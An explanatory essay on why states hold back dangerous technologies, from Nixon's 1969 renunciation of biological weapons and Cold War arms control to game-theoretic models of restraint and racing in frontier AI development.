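# Why states hold back dangerous technologies: deterrence, restraint and cooperation from arms control to advanced AI

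## Deterrence, restraint and harm that crosses borders

States sometimes hold back from dangerous technologies they could build and use. The United States did so on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons. He said in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that they have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause epidemics around the world. A contagious disease could spread beyond the enemy's borders and infect the country that released it.

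States have also held back because they feared retaliation, or because using a weapon had become unacceptable. Scholars and officials now ask which of these reasons would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind.

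### Use, development and release

Restraint is a state's decision not to build, use or release a technology when it could. A country that lacks the laboratories to make a weapon is therefore not showing restraint by going without it.

A state can limit its use of a weapon while keeping the weapon. In his speech, Nixon promised that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons, whether to kill or to incapacitate. He went further on biological weapons, limiting the programme to defensive research and asking the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks. International law also restricted use before possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and later conventions also prohibited making and storing biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence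 and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), points out that such bans create consequences for possession alone. A government that wants germ weapons now has to develop them in secret and risk wide condemnation if the evidence leaks.

States can refuse to share a dangerous technology while keeping it themselves. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), describes such a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states that had them agreed not to help anyone else get them but could keep their own. In AI, the nearest equivalent to sharing the technology is publishing a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, since anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run it.

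What to limit depends a good deal on what outsiders can check. Nye doubts that states could ever ban possession of cyber weapons. He argues that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program, and that a government that had destroyed its stockpile could quickly rebuild it. He would rather put certain targets off limits, such as the civilian power supply in peacetime.

### Four ways to dissuade an attacker

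To deter someone is to convince them that they would lose more than they would gain by acting. Nye lists four mechanisms that can do this in cyberspace: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Purists reserve the word "deterrence" for punishment, or for punishment and denial, but Nye treats the disagreement as mostly semantic. He meant the list for cyber attacks, but it also applies to older weapons, from which he takes many of his examples.

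Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening retaliation. It dominated Cold War thinking because neither side could defend itself well against nuclear attack. The retaliation can take a different form from the original act. For cyber attacks, Nye cites the analyst Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which rises from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber and physical force to nuclear weapons.

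To punish an attacker, however, a state has to know who it is. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and saying so credibly, is fairly easy for a missile but often slow for a computer intrusion. After thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang. A government that had retaliated on the early suspicion would have punished the wrong party. Nye still thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the threat of punishment in cyberspace, because an attacker can never be certain how good the victim's intelligence is.

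The other difficulty is credibility. The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo on nuclear strategy that the economist Thomas Schelling sent President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling assumed that the Soviet Union would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack over West Berlin, so he proposed that the United States plan to use a few weapons to signal risk rather than to destroy targets. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze later called this a "mug's game". Each side would answer with more weapons than the last time, he said, until one sought the advantage of a full first strike. Gavin concludes that the prospect was so horrifying that a president would probably never have used the weapons. Fear of the consequences can thus restrain the government that makes a threat, and an opponent who sees this has less to fear.

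Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The US National Academies' *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* gives missile defences and chemical protective suits as examples. Nye adds resilience, the ability to recover quickly, and suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently had it understood how well the United States would recover. Defences can also work by using up an attacker's time and money. They work against any attacker, so the defender does not need to know who is attacking. But they are seldom complete. Nye expects the military and intelligence agencies of major powers to get through most of them, and the National Academies add that decades of experience show how hard it is to protect the networks of a whole society.

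Entanglement is mutual dependence that means a state would harm itself by attacking a rival. It can hold a state back even when the victim cannot defend itself or retaliate. Nye recounts that in 2009 China's military urged the government to sell some of its large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, so it has much less to lose from damaging its economic ties.

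Sceptics reply that European states went to war in 1914 even though their economies were closely tied. Nye answers that interdependence lowers the chance of conflict without removing it, and that the leaders of 1914 expected a short war with small losses. Pearl Harbor, which Nye himself brings up, is a harder case for his view. The United States had embargoed exports to Japan, and Japanese leaders came to fear strangulation if they did nothing. A state that uses another's dependence to put pressure on it can provoke the attack that dependence was supposed to discourage.

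Some writers call entanglement "self-deterrence", but that term is better kept for any case in which an actor holds back because the act could harm the actor itself, whatever the opponent does. The harm can return through trade, but germs, radioactive fallout and self-spreading computer code can also carry it back, even to a country that has no dealings with its enemy. In *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a 2017 book on cyber conflict, Perkovich and Levite suggest that commanders may choose not to use a cyber weapon simply because they cannot predict what it will do. They expect this inhibition to weaken in open war, when destruction and civilian deaths are already under way.

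The political scientist Robert Jervis had used the word "self-deterrence" in another sense, for fears that exist only in the mind of the deterred state. His example was the British belief that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a world war. Nye accepts that such mistakes occur but warns against assuming that every case is one, since a state that expects its own action to hurt it may be right.

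The last mechanism on Nye's list is norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law, and a taboo is a norm so strong that decision makers hardly consider breaking it. A state that violates a norm damages its reputation if others can tell who did it. Norms take time to form. In the 1950s the US Army deployed nuclear artillery and atomic land mines, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Eisenhower in 1954 and 1955 that some positions in Asia could not be defended without nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused to use them. In Nye's account, each further decade without nuclear use meant that a state would suffer more for being the first to use nuclear weapons again.

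When a state does not act, it is hard to tell which mechanism held it back, or whether any did. American officials and commentators had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, but none had occurred when Nye wrote. Perhaps deterrence worked, or such attacks are harder to carry out than they sound, or nobody with the ability had a reason to try. Nye thinks only a careful reconstruction of what decision makers believed, and what they would otherwise have done, can settle such questions. The state may also be too large a unit of analysis. In the 2009 dispute over dollars, the Chinese army and central bank considered the same act and reached opposite conclusions.

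### Why states undercount the harm they do abroad

Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an "externality". Cross-border harm is an example, since the government that takes the risk bears only part of the damage. Nye gives the domestic parallel of careless computer security, which often harms a country more than it harms the individuals and firms responsible, so they have too little reason to fix it. He proposes rules on reporting attacks and an insurance market with higher premiums for bad practice. A national government can impose such rules on its firms, but no comparable authority can impose them on governments.

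A little arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Suppose that an operation is worth *B* to the state considering it and would do damage worth *H* in total, wherever the damage falls. A share *s* of that damage comes back to the state itself. If the state looks only to its own interest, it holds back when

*sH* > *B*,

whereas a decision that counted everyone's losses would require it to hold back whenever *H* > *B*. Take invented figures: a gain of 10, total damage of 100 and a share of 5 per cent. The state loses 5 and goes ahead, although everyone else loses 95. If the share rises to 20 per cent, the state loses 20 and stops.

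Nye's mechanisms change different parts of this sum. Denial lowers *B*, because an attack that will probably fail is worth less. Entanglement raises *s*. Punishment and norms add costs of their own, *P* and *N*, so that the full condition for holding back becomes

*sH* + *P* + *N* > *B*.

Self-deterrence depends only on *sH*, the harm that falls back on the user. It may therefore be stronger for a moderately powerful weapon that reliably harms its user than for a far more destructive one whose effects fall mostly on others. The size of a danger to the world is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a particular state will refrain from causing it.

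Decision-makers can only estimate all these quantities, and their estimates can be wrong. A government that believed it could vaccinate its own population would expect less of an epidemic's harm to fall on its own people, and might go ahead on that belief even if the vaccine later failed. The National Academies also caution that some actors see that they stand to lose more than they gain and go ahead anyway, out of religious or political conviction or a faith in luck.

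### Cooperation between potential enemies

If states undercount the harm they do to one another, they may do better by agreeing on limits, and the states with most reason to agree are often rivals. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin put this idea at the centre of arms control, which they define as cooperation between potential enemies over their military forces. Michael Krepon, who quotes their definition in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), considers it the most widely used. Their approach starts from the observation that the relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes.

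The claim was bolder than it now sounds. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate about some things. But Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Their reasoning was based on the fear of surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage and both sides think war is likely, even a peaceful state has a reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Each side's preparations confirm the other's fears. Weapons that can survive a first strike reduce this pressure, because a state that is sure it can retaliate later has no need to hurry.

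For the same reason, arms control differs from disarmament. Larsen and Wirtz note in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) that rivals might even agree to have more of some weapons if this made a crisis less dangerous. Arms control also does not require a treaty. In Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Krepon stresses that Schelling and Halperin allowed for unilateral steps and tacit understandings.

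According to Jervis, deterrence theorists worry that an aggressor will mistakenly dismiss a threat, while arms control theorists worry that a nervous rival will mistakenly dismiss a reassurance. Their advice often conflicts in practice. Gavin finds this conflict in Schelling's own work. Around the time Schelling was writing about stability with Halperin, he was advising Kennedy on how to frighten the Soviet Union with nuclear signals.

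Critics of arms control have a good argument that if wars come mainly from aggressive states, reassurance will do little and a limit may hamper the defender. Jervis partly agrees, attributing the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to the ingenuity of negotiators. But he maintains that hostile states can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and nuclear weapons enlarged that interest. The remaining room for agreement depends on the rival's aims, which are usually the point in dispute.

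Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as setting up a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding between states without limiting their capabilities. *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), includes exchanging information on military budgets, giving notice of missile tests and inviting foreign observers to exercises. It also includes caps on the number of weapons in use, which most people would call arms control, so official usage is looser than this definition. The distinction is still useful, because a hotline leaves both states free to build whatever they like, so they can often agree on one when they can agree on little else.

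This modesty has made such measures attractive for AI. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed them to manage the risks of military competition in AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents among the options. The security publication Lawfare connects the revival of these measures to the political difficulty of making treaties and bans, or even keeping existing ones. It also reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin a dialogue between their governments on AI.

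## When the risk of harming itself holds a state back

The condition *sH* > *B* applies to a state that decides alone. A state with a rival must also consider what the rival will do, which can reverse its decision even if the gain and the harm stay the same.

### Two states and a shared danger

In this example, which uses invented figures, two states can each use a dangerous technology or hold back. Each state that uses it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. A disaster does total harm of 1,000. Each of the two states bears a share *s* of that harm, and other countries bear the rest. A second disaster adds no further harm. If only one state uses the technology, it gains 10 and the other loses 20 because it has fallen behind. If both use it, the advantages cancel out.

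A lone user causes expected harm of 100, a tenth of 1,000. If both states use the technology, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, and the expected harm is 190. Each state's payoffs are then:

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.15 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It alone uses | 10 − 100*s* | 5 | −5 | −20 |
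| Only the rival uses | −20 − 100*s* | −25 | −35 | −50 |
| Both use | −190*s* | −9.5 | −28.5 | −57 |

When each state bears 5 per cent of the expected harm, it does better by using the technology whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −9.5 instead of −25 if the rival goes ahead. Both states therefore use it and lose 9.5 each, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Other countries bear the remaining 171 of the 190 in expected harm.

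With a share of 15 per cent, a state that uses the technology alone loses 5, so it will hold back if it is sure that its rival will too. But if the rival goes ahead, the state loses 28.5 by joining in and 35 by holding back. Both holding back and both going ahead are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither state would want to change its choice on its own. Both states prefer to hold back together, but each needs assurance that the other will. A state should hold back only while it puts the chance that its rival will use the technology below about 43 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the share. At 11 per cent, a one-in-ten chance is enough for the state to go ahead, whereas at 20 per cent it should hold back unless it puts the chance above 83 per cent.

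The fear of surprise attack has the same structure. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) compares it to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night, when both would prefer that the burglar left. AI company heads have described their own position in similar terms. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought such a deal very hard to enforce.

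With a share of 30 per cent, a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. Even if the rival goes ahead, the state loses 50 by holding back and 57 by joining in.

In general, a state no longer gains from using the technology alone once its share passes 10 per cent, but it still gains from joining a rival until its share reaches about 22 per cent. A state with a share of 20 per cent would hold back if it were deciding alone, but a rival can still draw it in.

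More elaborate models produce much the same pattern. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high levels constant racing no longer is. Faster safety research favours restraint, but even research that nearly keeps pace with the technology does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

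Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, if the states are equally capable and the race is winner-takes-all, with small leads counting for a lot, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control of the AI would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if losing control would be nearly nine times as bad. Between those figures, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races, because cutting corners is the weaker state's only real chance of winning.

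All these models imply that states can hold back if the possible disaster is large enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this for a race that has already begun. He argues that if the disaster would strike winner and loser alike, a state faces the same harm whether it deploys or waits, so states keep racing however terrible the disaster would be.

Whether he is right depends on how much danger the second user adds. In the payoff model, a state with a share of 30 per cent holds back against an active rival because its own use would raise the chance of disaster from 10 to 19 per cent. If its own use added no danger, it would face the same expected harm of 30 either way and would lose a further 20 by holding back. Two laboratories that handle germs create two separate chances of a leak, but two states racing towards a single decisive invention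 may create little more danger than one. Even then, mutual restraint remains stable if neither state has started. Tan draws a similar distinction between his model and one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins. The argument therefore supports reaching an agreement early more strongly than it supports the view that agreement is impossible.

### What a threat of retaliation adds

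Retaliation can hold a state back when self-harm is too small to do so. With a share of 5 per cent, a lone user gains 5, so an expected penalty above 5 removes the temptation. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the user sees an even chance that its victim will identify it and carry out the threat. The expected penalty is then 10 and lone use is worth −5, the same as at a share of 15 per cent with no threat. Mutual restraint is again stable.

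Restraint that depends on a threat is more fragile, however. Once both states are using the technology, neither is likely to punish the other, so the penalty disappears and joining a rival is still better than holding back by 15.5. A state would now give up restraint once it put the chance of its rival's use above 24 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the deterrent was the harm the technology would do to its user. That harm does not depend on anyone being able to identify the user or willing to punish it.

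A victim could also retaliate with the same technology. If it does so before the first user's advantage has taken hold, the first user ends up with −9.5 instead of 5 and would have done better not to start. The threat is believable because retaliating improves the victim's own position from −25 to −9.5. With a share of 30 per cent, however, retaliating would worsen the victim's position from −50 to −57, so it would have no reason to do so. A state that wants to punish the use of a technology that reliably harms its user will therefore need some other penalty. Any response has to come in time, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause around that constraint.

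### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

In the payoff model, the chance of disaster is a side effect of using a technology. A state can also create that risk deliberately to pressure an opponent.

Schelling starts from the fact that carrying out a serious threat usually hurts both sides. A government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it may not, and its opponent will guess that it would prefer not to when the time comes. He therefore describes a threat whose execution the threatening government only partly controls. When forces go on alert in a crisis, a false alarm, a panic or a misread signal becomes more likely to start a war that neither government chose. An aggressor who understands this has a reason to hold back even if he is sure his opponent would never choose war.

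Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But the threat is more convincing if he starts rocking the boat.

A threat is easier to carry out when it creates only a small chance of war. Suppose that each side would lose 200 in a war. A state that would lose 20 by giving way has no reason to start that war on purpose, but it might accept a one-in-twenty chance of it, which is an expected loss of 10. The opponent faces the same expected loss, which outweighs the 5 it would gain as the lone user in the prisoner's dilemma. If the opponent goes ahead anyway, the threatening state still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war, and avoiding it once gives the opponent little evidence that going ahead again would be safe.

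The method works only if the danger is real and the opponent can end it by backing down. Schelling describes the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, where neither the climbers nor the onlookers know exactly how great the risk of slipping is. He concedes that an opponent may wait for the other side to lose its nerve. The risk also accumulates when a government relies on such threats repeatedly. Ten crises, each with a one-in-twenty chance of war, carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one war.

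### When nobody knows where disaster begins

If a vague risk of catastrophe can frighten an opponent, it might also help states to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a larger sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

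Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the threshold was still 150, but a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20. In the third, the loss was fixed and the wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200, and in the fourth the wheel set both.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss avoided it, as did all ten groups that were unsure only of its size. Cooperation usually failed when the threshold was uncertain. Of the 20 groups in that position, 16 contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

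Contributions averaged about 151 chips with full information but 77 with an uncertain threshold, even though players facing the uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged.

The players' incentives explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the last player can complete the total for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the group €2, but it costs the buyer €1, so no player gains by buying more even though the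 group would gain if everyone did.

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when a threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicted that groups would succeed when the uncertainty was small and fail when it was large. As predicted, they found a dividing line near which behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty. Even a very uncertain threshold may be better than none. According to a review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face one than when they face no threshold.

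The payoff model gives a similar result for two states. A state that would bear 5 per cent of the harm holds back if it knows that using the technology will cause the disaster, because it would lose 50 to gain 10. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, its expected loss is only 5, so it goes ahead. An uncertain danger therefore restrains only a state that would bear a large part of the harm.

That partly reconciles the experiment with Schelling. A nuclear power expects to suffer enormous harm in a nuclear war, and it can usually tell which of its own steps would bring war closer. Each student bore only a tenth of the group's loss, and no single chip clearly mattered. The students also played once, for small sums, and could not respond to a player who broke a pledge, whereas two governments that watch each other for years can respond to what they see.

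### What rivals know about each other in a race

A state may also be uncertain about how far its rival has got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each of two states has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *q*. The chance that state 1 wins the race is

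exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal. When it is very high, the state with even slightly better performance almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a safe loss is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's victory.

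In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety. A leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance.

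Openness about capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer when luck matters a good deal, and secrecy is safer when the race is highly decisive. With their illustrative values, the safer option changes at *m* = 6. If states do not know even their own capabilities, the race is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help.

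Their best historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed that the country was far behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The bluff backfired badly, but the case fits the model only loosely, because the United States built a larger arsenal without clearly taking less care.

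Enmity makes every version of the race more dangerous, because a state that dreads its rival's victory will give up more safety to prevent it. In the payoff model, a state that loses 20 by falling behind holds back against an active rival only once its share passes 22 per cent. If it lost 10 instead, that threshold would drop to 11 per cent. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize for this reason. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also finds that a state that is behind a moderately hostile rival does not use the technology unless it catches up.

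Knowing whether a rival has *stopped* is different from knowing how capable it is. In the model of *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, very slow news of a rival's stop can make racing forever an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can't expect its rival to respond soon. Speeding up the news eventually helps, but intermediate speeds can do harm. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a firm that expects to learn of its rival's stop fairly soon may wait to stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Secrecy about new capabilities can also undermine restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that breaking a mutual slowdown becomes more attractive when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

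### Optimism, short horizons and underestimated risk

Even a modest error in estimating the harm can remove self-deterrence. With a share of 15 per cent, a lone user should expect to lose 15 for a gain of 10. If its advisers put the chance of disaster at 6 per cent instead of 10, the expected loss falls to 9 and the government goes ahead. Smaller errors can have the same effect when they are multiplied together. A government that underestimates both the probability and its own share by a fifth expects to lose 9.6, which is also less than the gain.

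Restraint also requires both governments to judge the danger correctly, because the more optimistic one can start the race alone. Misjudging the rival can do as much damage as misjudging the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

Rivalry can have the same effects as optimism among people who make no mistakes. *Racing to Ruin* shows that two fully rational firms may push a technology as far as a single firm would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to give up. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the Magdeburg students failed because they had too little reason to contribute, not because they misjudged the danger. Their estimates of the threshold were accurate on average, whereas people in earlier studies overestimated a shared resource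 when its size was uncertain, and so took too much of it. Students who disliked risk contributed no more than the others.

Restraint is weaker still when the advantage comes first and the harm later, as often happens. If a government discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss of 15 that arrives after five years counts as only 9.3 today, less than the gain of 10. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes AI rivalry this way, with defeat by a more capable opponent as the immediate danger and AI that does not do what its makers intend as the later one. Roussel and colleagues add that a ruling party facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains that run against the country's long-term interest. A higher risk of extinction may also make people more impatient, so that they invest less in reducing it, according to work by Growiec and Prettner that Tan cites.

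Roussel and colleagues still hope that governments will come to take the danger seriously enough to pause. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Both show concern, but neither required a government to give up a lead, so they are little evidence of whether one would.

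Greater personal risk does not always make people more careful either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players therefore had a reason to hold back for their own sake, yet they chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. In an analysis not planned in advance, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

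## Restraint over weapons that spread: disease, fallout and weather

Self-deterrence should be strongest for technologies whose effects nobody can contain. Biological weapons, open-air nuclear tests and deliberate changes to the weather are all examples, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on each between 1963 and 1977. Nixon's decision on biological weapons is the best documented case because most of the papers behind it are now public.

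### The American review of 1969

In April 1969, Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a study of chemical and biological weapons. According to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. The Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides, had already fuelled that criticism. The biologist Matthew Meselson also sent studies to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and his former Harvard colleague, arguing that germ weapons were very risky and of little use.

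In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, summarised the results, calling biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target. The staff saw no clear military use for the lethal weapons. A country attacked with germs would take time to notice and strike back, and the enemy would then take more time to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, germ weapons would probably add nothing to the damage nuclear weapons had already done. Weapons meant to sicken rather than kill seemed useful only for a first strike on a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate.

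The staff concluded that keeping a full arsenal would do "unacceptable" political damage, with no military advantage to offset it. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) preferred to keep only defensive research.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the weapons deterred attack and cost only $7 million a year. He said that the United States could not verify what its enemies had, and that reopening its production plant, if it closed, would take two or three years. But he admitted that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and retaliation another two.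 "We don't know how it spreads," he added. Laird thought that germ weapons had no deterrent value. He also worried that their opponents would turn against chemical weapons, which he wanted to keep.

Nixon emphasised global epidemics when he announced the decision, but the secret papers treat uncontrollability mainly as a military defect. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do gains less from it, even if none of the harm reaches their own side. In the earlier inequality, this lowers *B* and leaves *sH* unchanged. The staff summary does not mention that the weapons could infect Americans, and in the minutes only DuBridge's remark about epidemics comes close.

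Nixon's next decision is further evidence that fear of contagion was not the main reason. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins (poisons that living things produce), which cannot start an epidemic.

The nuclear arsenal probably mattered more. Wheeler himself said that the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, so it could threaten punishment without having germ weapons of its own. A state without nuclear weapons might have kept an unpredictable weapon because it had nothing better. But neither the nuclear arsenal nor the difficulty of controlling germs was new in 1969, so they do not explain why the decision came then. Public criticism and the review itself, which Nixon called the first thorough one at presidential level, explain the timing better.

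Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners also feared proliferation, because poor countries might acquire cheap germ weapons to offset American nuclear weapons. It says Nixon wanted to mislead these countries into thinking that germ weapons had little military value, although secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a very large scale. The staff papers support only part of this account. The papers were secret and had no foreign audience to mislead, yet staff still judged the weapons to be of doubtful use. That judgement depended on American circumstances, and a government without nuclear weapons could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

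### A ban without inspectors

In 1969, Britain had proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, and Nixon endorsed its principles. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed a ban on research from the British draft.

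The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

The United States could accept a treaty that nobody could check because it had already decided to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it had little to lose if the Soviet Union cheated. But such a treaty gives a government that still wants the weapons little reason to stop pursuing them.

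Outsiders also found it hard to tell defensive work from offensive work. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decision, still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. A Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in breach of Nixon's order.

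### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, according to Leitenberg, and some of them belonged to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The production plants could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

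The Soviet records remain closed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme but took no part in high-level decisions. His account of the motives is therefore partly inference.

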